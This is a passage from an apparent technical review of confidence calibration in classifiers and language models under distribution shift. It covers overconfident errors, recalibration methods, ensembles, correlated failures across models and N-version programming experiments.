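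Clean evidence helped most, but its author knew the answers, so this result is an upper limit on what evidence can do. Models still had an average confidence of 85.4% in the few high-risk errors that remained. Adding the distracting sentence reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it raised the number of high-risk errors by about a third, or roughly two per model, and the average confidence in them to 88.3%. Across models and conditions, each extra point of accuracy went with 0.4 points more confidence in the wrong answers.

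Voting hardly helped. For eight of the models, Wind and colleagues took the majority answer from up to 20 samples, which reduced closed-book high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. They also had four groups of three models vote. On average, a group did slightly worse than its best member. This is a demanding comparison, because the best member can be identified only from the test results.

All three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions in the closed-book condition and 6.5% with standard retrieval. For the high-capacity group (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1), the figure with standard retrieval was 9.0%. That group got 13.0% of questions wrong in total, so all three models chose the same wrong option in about seven in ten of its errors. All 34 models answered one question wrong, and 33 of them picked a high-risk option.

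The exact rates are uncertain. A second radiologist agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk in only 59.8% of cases. The second tended to mark more options as high-risk, so the rate of dangerous errors could be higher than the table shows. The test is also small, and even a model with no high-risk errors on 200 questions could have a true rate of 1.5%.

### Agents that misjudge their own work

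An agent may take many steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real problems in large programs. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the first would succeed before, during and after the first agent's work. It could read the code but not run it.

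| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Predicted three quarters of the way through | Predicted after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' predictions of success fell during both successful and failed attempts, so a drop is not good evidence that an agent has noticed trouble. Claude Opus 4.5's predictions fell slightly further on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Stopping an agent when its prediction drops would therefore interrupt successful attempts about as often as failing ones.

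Seeing the finished work did not improve the predictions either. Their AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 afterwards, slightly lower than the 0.53 to 0.64 for predictions made before any work began, though with only 100 tasks this difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, the predicted chance of success was 45% beforehand because the agent did not know the exact name of a browser setting. The prediction rose to 82% after the agent read a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

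Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the predictions by about the same amount on successes and failures, so they were no more useful for distinguishing the two.

These models predate the second half of 2026, and the tasks have since become easy. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* show a 99.4% success rate for Claude Opus 5 on a newer version of SWE-bench Pro, which leaves little room for overconfidence. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests paid remote work, is only 21%, and the leaderboards don't show what success rate the agents would have predicted.

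Confidence measured at the end of a long task can also be misleading. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each goes right 99% of the time independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds about 60% of the time, but its confidence in the last step could be 99% and still be calibrated for that step. Zhang and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain why confidence in the final step tends to be too high as an estimate of success on the whole task.

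Whether an agent completes a task also depends partly on luck. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out four scientific tasks under hundreds of different settings, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. An accurate prediction of a task's difficulty can therefore fail to show that a particular attempt has gone wrong. Hathidara found this weakness in an agent trained to predict its own success. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is the more important ability when an action can't be undone.

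### Humanity's Last Exam and the newest models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, runs it with the Center for AI Safety. Each model states a confidence with its answer, and the published calibration error is

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)² )

This uses the same bins as ECE but squares the gaps, so it is never smaller than the ECE of the same answers in the same bins. Scale AI published the first two rows below in 2025, and the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the others from Scale's table of May 2026. The last column is the error a model would have with the same accuracy if it gave every answer 100% confidence:

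| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Calibration errors on HLE have fallen a lot. In August 2025, 28 of the 33 models in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* table had an error of 70 or more, and none of the most accurate models is near that now. But much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only slightly below that of an equally accurate model that is always certain. The much older o3 did far better by this standard.

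HLE probably exaggerates overconfidence somewhat. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, its questions were chosen to be hard for existing models, and it includes only those that several leading models of the time had failed. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, so a model can lose marks for a confident, correct answer. According to another version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research group FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A corrected version has since appeared. Wrong reference answers alone are unlikely to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50, since they would have to affect nearly half the exam.

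Calibration figures are hard to find for models released in the second half of 2026. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) table lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. The leaderboard for HLE Diamond, another version of the exam, lists an accuracy of 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, also without a calibration error. Tests such as AA-Omniscience, which penalise wrong answers but not refusals, do not measure calibration. One also cannot infer a model's calibration from its accuracy. The models in second and third place in Scale's current table have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

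## Recalibrating the probabilities

If a system's confidences are wrong in a consistent way, the builder can correct them without retraining the system. For example, if answers given with 88% confidence are right 95% of the time, the system can report 95% instead. Recalibration learns this correction from a calibration set of held-out cases with known answers. As Guo and colleagues note, it assumes that the calibration set and the new cases come from the same distribution, which is not true under distribution shift.

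### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, T, and takes four steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on the calibration set and keep the logits.
2. Divide every logit by a trial value of T and apply softmax.
3. For each case, take minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and average these losses.
4. Repeat with other values of T until the average loss is as small as possible.

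The system then uses this T for every new case, which doesn't change its answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves the answers unchanged. It also proves that only one T is best if the calibration set contains at least one error, which makes that T easy to find.

Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 2 between its logits on each of 100 calibration cases. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, but 95 of its answers are right:

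| T | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 88.1% | 0.227 |
| 0.68 | 95.0% | 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.218 |

The best T is 2/ln(95/5), or about 0.68. This T also applies to gaps that never occurred in the calibration set. The probability for a new case with a gap of 4 would rise from 98.2% to 99.7%. If the system acts alone above 99%, then after recalibration it would act on this case without any evidence about cases with that gap.

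If the model makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence approaches 100%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the set is too small. When errors are rare, even a large set may be too small, since a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of making no errors on a set of 1,000. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, so that recalibration can lower confidence but not raise it.

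### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a single number. It sorts the calibration cases by score, counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and finds the steps that best match these outcomes without going down as the score rises. The height of each step is the accuracy of the cases on it.

Isotonic regression can correct errors that no single temperature can, but it needs more data. On the CIFAR-100 network where temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.26%, isotonic regression only reached 4.99%. It can also be overconfident about the highest scores. If the 50 highest-scoring calibration cases are all correct, it gives new cases with scores that high a confidence of 100%, even though 50 cases without an error only show that the error rate is below about 6%.

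### When recalibration backfires

Suppose a shift cuts the accuracy of the two-class model at a gap of 2 from 95% to 80%. The original model still gives 88%, 8 points too high, while the recalibrated one gives 95%, 15 points too high. Recalibration made some of the newer image classifiers in the tests by Hekler and colleagues worse in this way.

An overconfident model gets a temperature T above 1, which correctly lowers its confidence, though usually not by enough. Keeping T at 1 or above would have left the example model's confidence at 88%. The model would then be underconfident by 7 points on familiar cases, so the system would pass more of them to a person.

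Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace the problem to the ratio of wrong to right answers in the calibration set. They built calibration sets with different ratios from ImageNet photographs, fitted a temperature to each, and tested these temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Calibration was good when the ratio was close to its original value of 0.27 and poorer when it was very different. A shift usually raises the ratio in deployment, so a temperature fitted to familiar images suits an easier task than the one the system faces.

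Their remedy fits one calibrator to the ordinary set and another to a set with ten wrong answers for every right one, then blends the two. The weight on the ordinary calibrator is the average confidence on new, unlabelled images divided by the average confidence on the calibration set. This improved several recalibration methods on shifted benchmarks, but it relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. On cloudy satellite images, the models' accuracy collapsed but their average confidence stayed close to 70%, so the ordinary calibrator would still have had a weight of about 0.8.

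### Eight tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers and compared ways of recalibrating them on eight tasks:

| Task | Familiar images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays | One collection | Another, with different scanners, patients and prevalence |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | United States | India and France, with different equipment |
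| Breast density on mammograms | One scanner | Five other scanners and another type of image |
| Tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two others, which stain slides differently |
| Wild animals, 182 classes | Some locations | New locations |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |
| Living things, 17 classes | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
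| Mixed objects and animals, 30 classes | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |

Adding unrelated images to the calibration set helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. For single models, calibrators fitted with these outliers gave the best calibration on the changed images across all eight tasks. The outliers helped even in the medical tasks, whose images look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with outliers did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts.

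The two-class example shows how outliers affect a single temperature. Adding ten outliers that also have a gap of 2, each counted as half right and half wrong, gives the set the equivalent of 100 right answers in 110 cases. The best T rises from 0.68 to 0.87, and confidence falls from 95% to 91%. The model is then 11 points too confident after the shift instead of 15, but 4 points underconfident on familiar cases. The outliers lower confidence on every case, so they add a margin of caution but do not help the model recognise changed images.

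Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration on changed images tended to come with worse, sometimes much worse, calibration on familiar ones. This is probably a good trade if errors are fatal and a person can handle the extra referrals. But the best number of outliers varied between tasks, and a builder without labelled examples of the shift can't tell whether the margin is wide enough.

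Training also affected calibration. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and outliers helped them too. A comparison of model sizes suggested that this was due to pretraining rather than size. Training with softened labels and a penalty on very confident predictions halved the ECE on changed images in the two subgroup tasks, but had no consistent benefit once the models were recalibrated.

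Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three randomly chosen models. The advice on outliers is reversed here, because adding them often made the ensembles worse on both changed and familiar images. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging gave a lower ECE on changed images than fitting one to the average, but the second method was usually better on familiar images.

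One likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree. A temperature fitted afterwards can raise it again, and including outliers in the fit can lower it too far. Anyone building an ensemble should therefore recalibrate each model without outliers and then average. Doing this with models adapted from pretrained networks gave the best calibration in the study. These results are averages over all images, though, so they don't show how many errors remained above a strict confidence threshold.

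### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only the frequency of each class has changed, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction, but the builder has to know the new frequencies. The builder can estimate them from unlabelled cases.

Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. It comes from a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. At a new clinic, 10.8% of all patients get a high score. If a share q of them is ill, then

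0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.108

so q is 1%. A high score used to mean a 50% chance of illness and now means about 8%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any number of classes. The method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. It works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means ill and healthy patients must get high scores at different rates.

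An older method, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Use Bayes' rule to adjust each new patient's probability to the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.
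4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the estimate falls from 10% to 6.5%, then 4.8%, and eventually settles at 1%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the method needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier, so it is worth recalibrating first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) cites experiments in which recalibration followed by this method beat retraining the classifier for the new frequencies.

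Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before, and they can be dangerous when it doesn't. Suppose that the illness rate at the new clinic is still 10%, but its scanner produces blurrier images, so 45% of ill patients and 7% of healthy ones get a high score. In total, 10.8% of patients again get a high score, so the corrected estimate is again that only 1% are ill. The correction lowers the stated risk for patients with a low score from 1.2% to 0.1%, although their true risk is 6.2%. A sample of confirmed diagnoses could reveal this mistake, which can't be detected from the unlabelled scores alone.

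The estimate is also imprecise for rare diseases. With 1,000 patients at the new clinic, the 95% margin of error on q is about 2.4 percentage points, which is more than twice the prevalence.

### Training a language model to state its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, in a method they call RLCR. If the model states confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

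reward = y − (q − y)²

At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic penalty, can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. A calibrated answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knows to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, but it barely penalizes miscalibration near 100% confidence. A model that states 99.99% when its true chance of being right is 99% loses only about 0.0001 of the reward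 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. On new questions of this kind, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but the error was still seven times as large as on familiar ones.

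Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training compares this with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. They trained models only on mathematics and tested the second estimate on other subjects. These are the ECEs for a model with 30 billion parameters:

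| Questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | Ordinary training | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 82% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The result on GPQA is impressive because the model had no calibration training on science questions. But on SimpleQA, where nearly every answer was wrong, even CALIBER left the model far too confident. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model had a lower error on SimpleQA (0.296) and a higher one on GPQA (0.093), so one can't predict the error on a new task from the results on mathematics.

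### Recalibrating across subjects and without labels

A temperature fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also propose a training method, CALM, that solves two nested problems. The inner one trains the model to give right answers. The outer one adjusts temperature-like settings for each token to spread the model's probabilities more widely, which counteracts overconfidence. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions:

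| Model | Untouched | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general instructions | CALM trained on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

When the calibration questions resembled the test questions, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. When general instructions were used instead, temperature scaling left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than no recalibration did. CALM improved the calibration of all four models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, which is a serious drawback if each wrong answer can kill. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs.

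Labelled answers may be scarce as well. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates without them. The model answers each calibration question twice, and isotonic regression maps its confidence score to the rate at which the two answers agree. After calibration, the model answers each question only once. Across 36 combinations of models and tasks, this method cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069.

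When the calibration questions came from a different set of maths problems, however, recalibration raised the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.101 to 0.140. A version that learns a new score from the model's activations did better, with an average ECE of 0.110 over several shifts of language and subject, compared with 0.175 for raw token probabilities.

The method's mathematical guarantee concerns whether a model's two answers agree, not whether they are correct, and it no longer holds after a shift. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its two answers always agree, and recalibration will push its confidence in that error towards 100%. The radiology tests suggest that many dangerous errors are of this kind.

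### Two cases with the same score

Recalibration converts each score into a confidence, so two cases with the same score always get the same confidence. Suppose 1,000 scans have identical scores. The classifier is right to clear 990 of them, but the other 10 show a rare tumour that it always misses. Perfect recalibration gives all 1,000 a confidence of 99%. No function of the score can pick out the ten, so the system can either clear every scan and miss ten tumours or refer every scan and make 990 unnecessary referrals. If the tumour became ten times as common, recalibration on new labelled scans would lower the confidence to about 90% for every scan with that score.

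With two classes, temperature scaling keeps cases in the same order by score, so the AUROC does not change. A fixed confidence threshold can work better on the rescaled scores, but moving the threshold on the original scores would give exactly the same decisions.

The system needs information that the score does not contain to separate such cases. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that sets the temperature for each image based on how far its features lie from stored examples. The method improved calibration considerably on mammograms, had little effect on many of the other tasks, and worsened calibration on the tissue slides when combined with some calibrators.

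Training a language model can also improve discrimination, because it changes the model itself. RLCR raised the model's average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.54 to 0.68, so a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about two times in three. Calibration training does not always do this. In the CALIBER experiments on familiar mathematics questions, another method had an ECE of 0.023 on the larger model, the second lowest of the seven tested, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the wrong answers.

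## Combining several models or several answers

Recalibration can't separate two cases with the same score, but a second model may score them differently. If one network clears a scan and four others call it malignant, their disagreement provides information that the first network's score did not contain. An ensemble uses this information by averaging the models' predictions or taking a vote.

### Training the same network several times

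Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe:

1. Give a network random starting weights.
2. Train it on the full training set, with the examples in random order.
3. Repeat this with new starting weights, for five networks by default.
4. For each new case, average the probabilities from all the networks.

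Different starting points are enough to make the networks differ. The older technique of giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five.

Disagreement between the members is also a measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles were less certain about the letters, as they should be. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so disagreement does not reveal an input that misleads every member in the same way.

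### Why averaging lowers confidence

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that when an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence can never exceed their average confidence. If one member gives a 95% chance of illness and another gives 5%, each is 95% confident in its own answer, but the average is 50%. If both give 95%, the average is also 95%.

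Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, calculate the size of the drop for two classes. Let D be a model's Brier score minus the Brier score it would have if its probabilities were correct. D is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With K members,

D(ensemble) = average D of the members − (1/K²) × Σᵢⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

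where pᵢ is the probability from member i and E is the average over cases. The more the members differ, the more confidence the ensemble loses. This helps if the members are overconfident and does harm if they are already calibrated, as Rahaman and Thiery found on CIFAR-100:

| System | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
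| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble recalibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The recalibrated networks' average confidence was about 71%, close to their accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence could not be higher than that, but its accuracy was 78%, so it was underconfident. Both papers therefore recommend recalibrating after averaging.

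That advice is for familiar data. On changed images, Roschewitz and colleagues got a lower ECE by calibrating the models before averaging them instead of after. This order probably leaves the ensemble less confident, since recalibrating after averaging raised the ensemble's confidence in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

Averaging can also make an ensemble too underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained some networks on blends of two images, which tends to make them underconfident, and tested them on noisy photographs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble recalibrated after averaging. A builder should therefore try recalibrating both before and after averaging in the shift test.

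### An ensemble or one better network

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the members are calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues found that widening a single network did not give the same benefit. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) instead compared ensembles with single networks that perform equally well on familiar images.

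In one test, an ensemble of four small networks and a single larger network had about the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs of the same classes. Both improved on a single small network, and on much the same images. Across many designs, a system's performance on familiar images predicted its performance on changed ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. Mixing different designs in one ensemble made no difference. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles useful, because it is not always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble.

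They also tested whether disagreement gives a separate warning of unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble's uncertainty has two parts:

uncertainty of the ensemble = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

Here the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If two members give 90% and 50% for "ill", their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement between the members contributes the remaining 0.08.

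Disagreement was higher on changed images, but only because each member was less certain there. At the same level of uncertainty, members disagreed hardly more on changed images than on familiar ones. So if a shift leaves every member confident, one can't count on them to disagree.

### A cause that misleads every member

Suppose five members vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three members are:

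10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Now suppose that in 1% of cases something misleads all of them, such as a blur that hides a tumour. Each member is still wrong 5% of the time overall, but the vote can't be wrong less than 1% of the time:

| Members | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
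| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |
| 21 | about 1 in a billion | 1.000% |

A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence than it seems. Five members that agree would be wrong about once in 2.5 million times if their errors were independent, but with the common cause they are wrong about once in 82 times. A builder who assumed independence would be far more than 99.99% confident in answers that are right only 98.8% of the time.

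Distribution shift can make the common cause more frequent. If a new scanner blurs 10% of images instead of 1%, the error rate of a single member rises from 5% to 13.6%, while that of the five-member vote rises almost tenfold, from 1.06% to 10.1%.

Errors can overlap without any single cause that misleads everybody. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses members that all tend to find the same cases difficult. However many members vote, the error rate can't fall below

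Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is the error rate of each member, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 5% and ρ = 0.5, this floor is again 1%.

A stricter voting rule is often better than a majority when one kind of error is fatal. For example, the system could clear a patient only if all five members call the patient healthy. If errors were independent, this rule would miss about 1 in 3 million ill patients but send 23% of healthy patients to a doctor. With the common cause, it would still miss 1% of ill patients. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested such rules on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Setting the required number of votes according to the loss from each kind of error reduced the total loss by about 13% compared with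 a simple majority. The paper also shows that shared errors can change which number of votes is best.

Ensemble members that share a component share its faults. In the earlier example, where a new scanner shifted a feature, five final layers trained on that feature would all classify the same healthy patients as ill. Lehmann and colleagues' satellite ensembles had this weakness. Even networks trained separately share a gap if they use the same images, because none of them has been trained on a disease missing from those images.

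### How often language models fail together

Language models often make the same errors, even though they come from many companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. This is probably partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

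Models with a common origin shared the most errors. A Llama model that also reads images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Using models from different companies helped little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer, when both were wrong, only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

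Shared errors also weaken a system in which one model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models tested, including some of the leading ones of mid-2026, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). Neither voting nor any other rule for choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems.

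Pairwise correlations between models' errors can't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together in a quarter of cases, so a builder has to count joint failures directly.

Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). When a question has only a few options, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly.

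Voting can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, some groups of three models also voted unanimously for a wrong answer.

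Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable but less diverse groups on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten, for example 9.0 instead of 9.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers but left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That may be worthwhile if a person can take over the unanswered questions.

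### Asking one model many times

Repeated sampling from a single model measures how stable its answers are. A majority vote among the samples makes occasional errors rarer but frequent errors more common. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, the majority of nine samples is wrong about 10% of the time, but if it gets the question wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

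A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to families of related models, converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Nine samples from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and nine different models to about 2.1. The formula describes how much the vote count varies, so it can't show how often all the voters fail together.

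Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy were right 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than three samples from the best model. Similar accuracy matters because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Across all groups of three from a pool of 15 models with unequal accuracy, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member.

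### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers met the same problem in multi-version programming, where separately written programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

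Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's statistics imply about 126 such inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Some had forgotten one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They stressed that they had tested only one problem and that voting might still be useful. But they advised against relying on it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

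Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and Knight and Leveson called the criticisms inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

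Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Even among pairs of programs written in different languages, when both programs had failures, 81 of 146 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

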